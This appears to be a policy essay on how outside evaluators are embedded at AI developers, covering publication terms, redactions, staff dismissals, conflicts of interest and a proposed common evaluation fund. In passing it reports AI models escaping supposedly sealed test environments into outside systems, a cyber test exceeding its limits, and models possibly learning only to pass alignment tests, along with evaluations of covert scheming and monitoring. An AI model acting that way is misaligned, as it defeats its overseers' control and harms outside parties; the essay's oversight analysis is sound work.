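In mid-October, Reuters described talks over who decides what evaluators may see and publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Reuters' sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account.

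Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

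Some of OpenAI's recent contracts had been stricter than this reply suggests. In June, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the monitoring review they carried out over the summer. OpenAI may have changed its practice since it agreed to those terms, but it had that approval right only months before the reply.

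To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could not repeat its May report on four companies. If it covered only individuals, a small evaluator would need a separate team for each company.

### Anthropic's three tiers and METR's requests

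On 15 October, Anthropic published terms that were closer to Amodei's promise. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Approval before publication | Redactions | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrow investigation needs | Required | Anthropic can withhold approval of the whole report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Not required | Allowed, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None |
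| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Not required | Allowed in narrowly defined categories, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A trial period is a normal way to build trust, but here the company under review decides whether the reviewer's access and rights will expand. An evaluator that hopes they will has a reason to make its first report agreeable to the company.

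The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic's terms for METR meet some of these requests more fully than others.

METR's standard for access is what an employee studying similar questions would normally have. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), this ideally includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Evaluators seldom need customer data to judge whether a model might escape control, but they may need to know the architecture,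 for example if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is generous, but it does not guarantee that interviews will be private. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem is unlikely to tell METR in front of a manager, so a company observer in the room could defeat the purpose of an interview.

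Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. METR had also asked for timely publication, but Reuters' account of the terms includes no deadline. Without a deadline, a long argument over redactions could delay a report until the model it covers is out of date.

Anthropic's terms on redaction go beyond what METR requested. Anthropic still makes the final decision, but METR can explain what kind of material was removed and publicly question the decision, provided it does not reveal the material. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as open to redaction. METR's study of research speed, published three weeks later, is not a fair test of these terms, because that project had begun in August and Anthropic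 could redact anything non-public from it.

METR said its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This is a useful safeguard because readers can compare what Anthropic promised with what METR received.

### OpenAI's agreements of November

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal activity. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors published about the terms.

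| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting, on terms OpenAI did not detail |
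| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks; selected models, results and staff | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal during training? | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards its successes. METR can set its own priorities within that one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a second, wider review of monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

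Under the detailed protections Apollo negotiated, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those in OpenAI's earlier contract excerpt, which did not limit the grounds for refusal.

The terms on conversations are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but it means an honest employee's account is not enough for publication by itself, even when no document records what happened.

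Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

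These terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Ordinary employees can talk to colleagues without notifying management and can usually read at least some internal messages. Some of the critics have interests of their own (the parent company of Mother Jones, for example, is suing OpenAI), but this judgement rests on comparing Altman's promise with the published terms. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what an auditor would do first. The projects could still produce valuable findings, because each concerns a question that outsiders could not study without OpenAI's data.

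### The dismissals at OpenAI

The list of approved staff is sensitive at OpenAI because the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing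 its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers had described in public. OpenAI also told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond dealings with an outside evaluation group. It declined to give details,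 saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and gave their handling of information as the reason. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, and there is only the researchers' word for what managers told them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the stated reason was a pretext.

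The dismissals can affect evaluations in either case. If employees do not know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, their safest course is to say very little. METR and Redwood got the fuller set of Hugging Face transcripts only on their last visit, and an insider who felt free to point out what was missing could have saved them time. People on the approved list at least know they may talk. But the list does not protect an employee who has seen something worrying and is not on it, and OpenAI would learn who that person was.

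### Developers' reasons for setting limits

Trade secrets are the reason for restrictions that evaluators will find hardest to dismiss. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and people familiar with the October talks said both companies feared that embedded evaluators would take valuable methods to a rival. But the same information can matter for judging risk. For example, the causes of a research speed-up are commercially valuable, and evaluators must also know them to predict whether it will continue. The waiting period that Charnock and colleagues propose would reduce leaks through staff but would not settle disputes over what to publish.

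Developers also worry about lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its four agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An evaluator's report on such incidents could become evidence against the company. This is a good reason to withhold a company's confidential legal advice from evaluators, as Anthropic does. But the exclusion needs a narrow definition, because a company might otherwise have its lawyers run every internal investigation and claim privilege over all the resulting documents.

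Evaluators also take up staff time. OpenAI initially planned for METR and Redwood to spend two days on site, but their investigation took six days over three visits. Staff had to gather the data, explain it and answer questions, and they were presumably the same people who were repairing the safeguards. That may justify limiting the length and timing of visits, but it doesn't justify a company controlling what evaluators publish afterwards.

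Security incidents at METR in 2026 show that the fourth concern is more than theoretical. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that gives software access to a model, and later systematically probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Its precautions include six levels of confidentiality, logins only from approved devices and a log of slips and near misses. Some slips are mundane, such as leaving a sensitive project name in a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display.

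An evaluation can also harm people not involved in it. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended limits of a cyber test. The company attributed the incidents to the test set-ups and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. Poorly contained tests are especially dangerous when the testers have lowered the model's safeguards.

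Developers have made the same mistake, though. The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These cases justify strict containment for everyone who runs dangerous tests, inside or outside the company. They are little reason to let developers control evaluators' reports, except to delay the details of a weakness until the developer has had a reasonable time to fix it.

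Evaluators also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. Google has piloted a technical solution with the auditing institute AVERI. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that in this pilot, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. Such methods can remove some reasons for refusing access, but people still have to agree on what to publish.

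### How silent withdrawals mislead the public

If companies can withdraw without any announcement, the published reports can make problems look less common than they are, even if every report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and two of those three companies use their right to withdraw. The public then sees eight reports, of which one (12.5%) is unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%.

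In general, if there are n reviews, u of them are unfavourable, and w of the unfavourable ones disappear, the visible share is

(u − w) / (n − w)

If all three unfavourable reviews were withdrawn, the public would see only the seven favourable ones. Adding more evaluators would not help if they worked on the same terms. With 100 reviews, 30 of them unfavourable and 20 of those withdrawn, 12.5% of the published reviews would still be unfavourable.

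Different disclosure rules repair different parts of this.

| Rule | What the public sees | Share that could be unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can leave silently | Eight reports, one unfavourable | 12.5%, which is wrong |
| Evaluators disclose redactions in published reports | The same eight reports | 12.5%, which is wrong |
| Evaluators announce every review when it begins | Ten reviews, eight reports, one unfavourable and two missing | Between 10% and 30% |
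| Evaluators also name each company that withdraws | The same, with the two companies identified | Between 10% and 30% |
| Companies cannot stop publication | Ten reports, three unfavourable | 30% |

With an announcement at the start, readers can work out only a range, because they do not know what the two missing reports would have concluded. The announcement also gives companies with good results a reason to stay, since people would notice a withdrawal and might suspect a bad result. The companies that still withdraw are then more likely to have bad results, so readers can reasonably assume that the true share is near the top of the range.

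Removing the company's veto completely fixes the problem in the example, but only if reviews reach publication. A company could cut off access halfway through, before there are any findings to suppress, or argue about redactions for a year. The right to publish therefore works best with an announcement when the review starts, a deadline, and permission to publish a partial report if the company ends the review early. These rules still don't cover companies that never agree to a review. Readers would need to compare the reports with a list of all frontier developers to see which ones are missing.

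METR's May report had no protection against this problem because companies could withdraw from it silently. Anthropic's first tier is also vulnerable because Anthropic can refuse to approve a report, but it has announced SecureBio's review, so people could notice if that review never appeared. Anthropic has no veto in the second and third tiers. OpenAI's November announcement publicly lists its four projects. Apollo has promised two reports, so if only one appears, anyone can ask about the other.

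### Should the evidence itself be public?

Even if every report appeared on time, readers might learn only the evaluator's conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in a personal essay from 25 September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), that this is not enough, because the science of loss of control is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict.

An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it, and Cotra argues both are missing here. Companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is unclear whether training has made their models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.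 A statement that an evaluator had "verified" a company's safety would therefore rest largely on the evaluator's judgement.

Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in varied ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions.

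She expects three benefits. Companies would learn in detail how their rivals handle safety problems, which they can rarely discuss in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. A careless or overly friendly evaluator looks much like a good one when a report contains only a verdict, but other experts can find the mistakes if it also includes the evidence and methods.

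Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible, because evaluators have limited staff and companies need some redactions. She considers the report on the Hugging Face attack a fairly good example. It had an appendix on methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

The main argument for confidentiality, which Sam McCandlish gave for Anthropic's redactions in November, is that published evidence may help rivals go faster. Cotra's first benefit also depends on rivals learning from what a company publishes, since she wants companies to copy one another's safety methods from public reports. Her argument is therefore stronger for evidence that teaches competitors mostly about safety, such as transcripts of agents' misbehaviour or measurements of how much a company's monitoring misses. It is weaker for the reasons a company's research has sped up, which may help competitors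 speed up their own.

A confidential check by a second team of evaluators would avoid informing rivals, but it would not bring in the wider scientific community. The public would also have to trust two groups instead of one. Cotra notes that companies have tried to share evidence privately among themselves and found it very difficult.

Her standard is also stricter than the editorial independence that the companies promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask to remove the confidential evidence behind that finding. Apollo could therefore publish what it believes in its own words, but other scientists would have no way to check whether it is right.

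## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they depend on?

Readers who cannot check the evidence behind a report have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know what might bias it. An evaluator can depend on AI companies for money, staff, invitations to test models, and ideas about which risks matter. It may depend on them in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, refuses payment from AI companies but has worked in a research centre that also hosts some of their employees.

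### Money

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and relies on donations, including the roughly $71 million in commitments listed in its *Updates* in August 2026. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also names AISI, the British institute, as a supporter, so the two are not entirely independent of each other.

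The free model access that METR gets from AI companies is a benefit in kind, and METR uses it for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR could presumably pay for public models if the free access ended. It could not buy access to unreleased models, so it depends more on the companies' willingness to share those models than on free access to public ones.

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund two charities, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his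 organisation. Neither charity appears on METR's published list of supporters, though the list is not complete.

An indirect stake of this kind could still matter because it would give the donor a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation. Forbes estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the holder up to $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. But Protos reported no evidence that any donor had influenced a METR finding.

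Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He is partly concerned with appearances, because even an honest evaluator cannot reassure a public that does not trust it.

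A commercial evaluator depends on the developer more directly. In September 2026, Anthropic engaged Accenture, the consultancy that owns Faculty, to embed evaluators in the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a harsh report could also put at risk the wider partnership that the two companies announced in December 2025, which included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture would probably fail the condition in the evaluators' public letter of September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies.

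Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can cut its budget. Ministers can, and they also want AI companies to do business in Britain. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. AISI depends less on developers' money than Accenture does, but the government may have its own reasons to avoid conflict with developers.

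An evaluator's money can also come from a developer's rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Under AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, the company under test may not control the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard does not expressly forbid control by a competitor, although evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

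### People

Evaluators need staff who understand how companies build frontier models, and many such people have worked for those companies or may want to work there. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note that former employees may still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

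Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person with the conflict contributed to the assessment. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the result materially less. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. The test is sensible, but METR's own staff apply it.

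One of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR publicly disclosed the talks but answered "No" to AEF-1's question about employment, because that question covers only people who work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that the question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

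Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are ordinary career moves, and nothing suggests that any of these people slanted a finding, but readers need to know about such connections to take them into account.

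Strict rules, such as excluding everyone who had worked at an AI company in the past four years, would make it harder to recruit because they would rule out some of the best qualified people. AISI, for example, hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts. A rule that takes evaluators off a project while they discuss a job with the company under review would limit staffing much less, since it would exclude only a few people for a short time.

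### Selection

Evaluators that refuse payment from companies still depend on them for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind California's new laws on AI auditors, warns that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can pose a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman adds that the hope of future access can influence a current evaluation, and that AEF-1 cannot prevent this.

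Selection can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation by mistake, and that different evaluators' mistakes are independent. If a company can try k evaluators and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

The probability is 20% with one evaluator, 49% with three, and 67% with five. No evaluator has done anything wrong, but the published report is much less reliable than its evaluator's error rate suggests. A company that repeatedly hires whichever evaluator was most lenient last time would produce the same bias more slowly.

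### Ideas

Evaluators and developers may also share assumptions about which risks matter. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Miranda Bogen and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. Bogen and colleagues describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often have the same friends, professional networks and views on AI risk. They warn that this could create an ideological "monoculture".

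Kalkar and colleagues think this has already narrowed what evaluators examine. Many proposed laws and outside assessments focus on catastrophic risks. A draft bill from Anthropic, for example, would have the government act only on an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants would never meet that threshold, however many people it affected.

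Evaluators who share a view can still be right, and those who worried about loss of control were well prepared to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But they may all overlook the same things, and readers may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The Forum's letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. This would help most if some of those organisations came from outside the usual network.

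### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted to embed, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges praises this candour but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

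METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can be independent of the companies they depend on. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR also published weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and in November it said that the company's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published these findings. Unlike the May review, though, the November finding may have benefited Anthropic, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research has doubled in speed. The November finding is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

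The record cannot rule out subtler effects, such as softer wording or a question that nobody asked. METR and Redwood have acknowledged that wanting to keep companies cooperating affected how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack. Because METR has this incentive to be gentle, its criticisms are especially credible, but its reassurances deserve some discount. To illustrate with a made-up figure, suppose METR detected every serious danger but had a 50% chance of playing each one down. A reassuring report would then be no more informative than a test that misses half of all dangers, which in the earlier example lowered a 20% risk only to about 11%.

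The criticism about staffing is harder to answer. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The six people METR has placed at Anthropic are already about a sixth of METR's staff. Small teams can find real problems, as METR's single researcher did in March, but they have to leave most of the company unexamined. More money would not quickly solve this, because METR has funds but lacks qualified applicants.

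Gyges is also right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers and cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings a month after Gyges wrote, so METR can now put public pressure on the company. But Anthropic made this concession voluntarily and could refuse to renew it.

METR is therefore a useful source of evidence about Anthropic, but it is not the kind of check that Amodei's comparison with banking implies. Gyges goes further, writing that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The later terms are evidence against this, since a company that mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to give up its veto.

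### What went wrong in auditing and credit rating

Public companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Enron collapsed in 2001.

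Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its managers, now hires the auditor. An audit firm must also give up a client if one of the client's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the past year. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors' work. The company still pays its auditor, but these rules limit what the auditor can gain by pleasing it.

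Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give the top rating. Kalkar and colleagues describe how securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, which investors relied on until the housing market collapsed. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress strengthened oversight of the agencies and told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a neutral body would assign agencies to rate securities. The commission studied the system but did not adopt it, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Proposals to assign evaluators for AI would probably meet similar resistance.

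### How much does the payer influence the result?

The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

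- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Factories in the new system also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

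The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the central payment, because all the factories in the new system also got randomly assigned auditors and repeat checks. Emissions are also easier to verify than AI risks. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could repeat the measurements with the same instruments. The effect in AI evaluation could be larger or smaller, but there is little reason to think AI evaluators are immune to the same incentives.

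In medicine, too, studies of drugs and medical devices were about 27% more likely to report favourable results when the product's manufacturer sponsored them, according to a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues. The comparison was observational, and companies may sponsor trials of products that are more likely to work. But the reviewers could not explain the difference by the usual measures of study quality.

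### A common fund for evaluations

In a proposal about independent verification organisations (IVOs), Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A law would require the companies to contribute to a common fund, with fees that depend on the size of the company and the work involved.

| Body | What it does | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
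| Designation and oversight body | Decides which evaluators qualify and inspects their work | Cannot carry out evaluations |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees, assigns evaluators and pays them | Has no role in deciding who qualifies |
| IVO | Tests the system and reports its findings | Cannot sell advice to companies it evaluates |
| Skilled IVO panel | Gives a second opinion on disputed findings | Cannot have taken part in the original evaluation |
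| Arbitration authority | Settles disputes over access to information | Must be neutral between the two sides |

Evaluators would bid for each assignment with a plan that sets out the question, methods and evidence. An allocation committee would reject plans that lack the necessary expertise or security before comparing prices. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate assignments or choose competitively. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

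The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since either bonus would reward a particular answer. Evaluators who could not get enough information could report "insufficient evidence", so a company could not get a pass by withholding records.

The second-opinion panels follow a British model in which the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require a firm to pay for an independent expert to review it. In the AI version, the fund administrator would choose the panel and pay it from a protected reserve. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the review.

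Existing arrangements differ mainly in whether the payers can walk away.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Can the payers stop? |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and securities dealers | No, the law requires the fees |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies, since 1992 | No, the law requires the fees |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over content decisions | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million over six years | Meta cannot take the money back, but it can decline to add more |
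| International Accord on garment factory safety | Clothing brands that sign it | Brands can choose not to join |

A voluntary AI fund could start sooner, but it would have the same weakness as the Oversight Board and the Accord, because the company with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to join.

### What the fund would leave unsolved

The plan deals with financial conflicts and selection much better than with evaluators' personal ties and shared views. The evaluators and the second-opinion panels would come from the same small group of experts, many of whom have worked or have friends at the companies. If they all overlooked the same risk, the panel would confirm the mistake. Kalkar and colleagues suggest training and certification to enlarge the group, which will take years. They acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial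 ones, and leave them to further research.

A fund that developers pay into would still depend on the industry as a whole. If a few frontier developers paid most of the fees, they could lobby together for a smaller budget or a narrower list of tests. Having an independent public body approve the budget would help, but companies can lobby that body too.

Paying evaluators in stages would protect them from pressure but would not ensure that their conclusions are right. An evaluator could follow an approved plan, miss a danger and still receive its full fee. The Gujarat system addressed this with repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues include money for repeat tests and inspections of evaluators' work, but accuracy is hard to reward when nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk.

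Most of the necessary institutions do not exist, and lawmakers would have to create or empower them. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. They work for organisations including Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and want evaluations to cover ordinary uses of AI as well as frontier models, which would create far more work for evaluators.

Rotation would also lose some expertise. METR learned a great deal about Anthropic during its 11-week assessment, and the company's staff would have to explain much of this again to a new evaluator. An evaluator that stayed for years would understand the company better but would have more time to grow close to it. One compromise is to give evaluators fixed terms of several years and replace only part of the team at a time, so that some people who know the company always work alongside newcomers.

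## What happens when a government institute loses access?

A publicly funded government institute still depends on developers for access to their models. AISI, the British institute, has about £360 million of public money, according to The Star, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Despite AISI's greater funding, in September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from it, and the White House reportedly asked two companies to let American agencies test first.

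### What the voluntary agreements provided

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It tests models before release because developers agreed to let it, and the arrangement was unreliable at first. According to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not given the institute the early access promised at Bletchley Park.

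By 2026 the agreements were working better. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. AISI also received more than the public product. It runs its cyber tests with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*.

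That summer there were signs that this access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. In June the US government suddenly imposed export controls on the Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone days after releasing them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. In July a Commons committee cited such restrictions when it warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

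### The events of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release.

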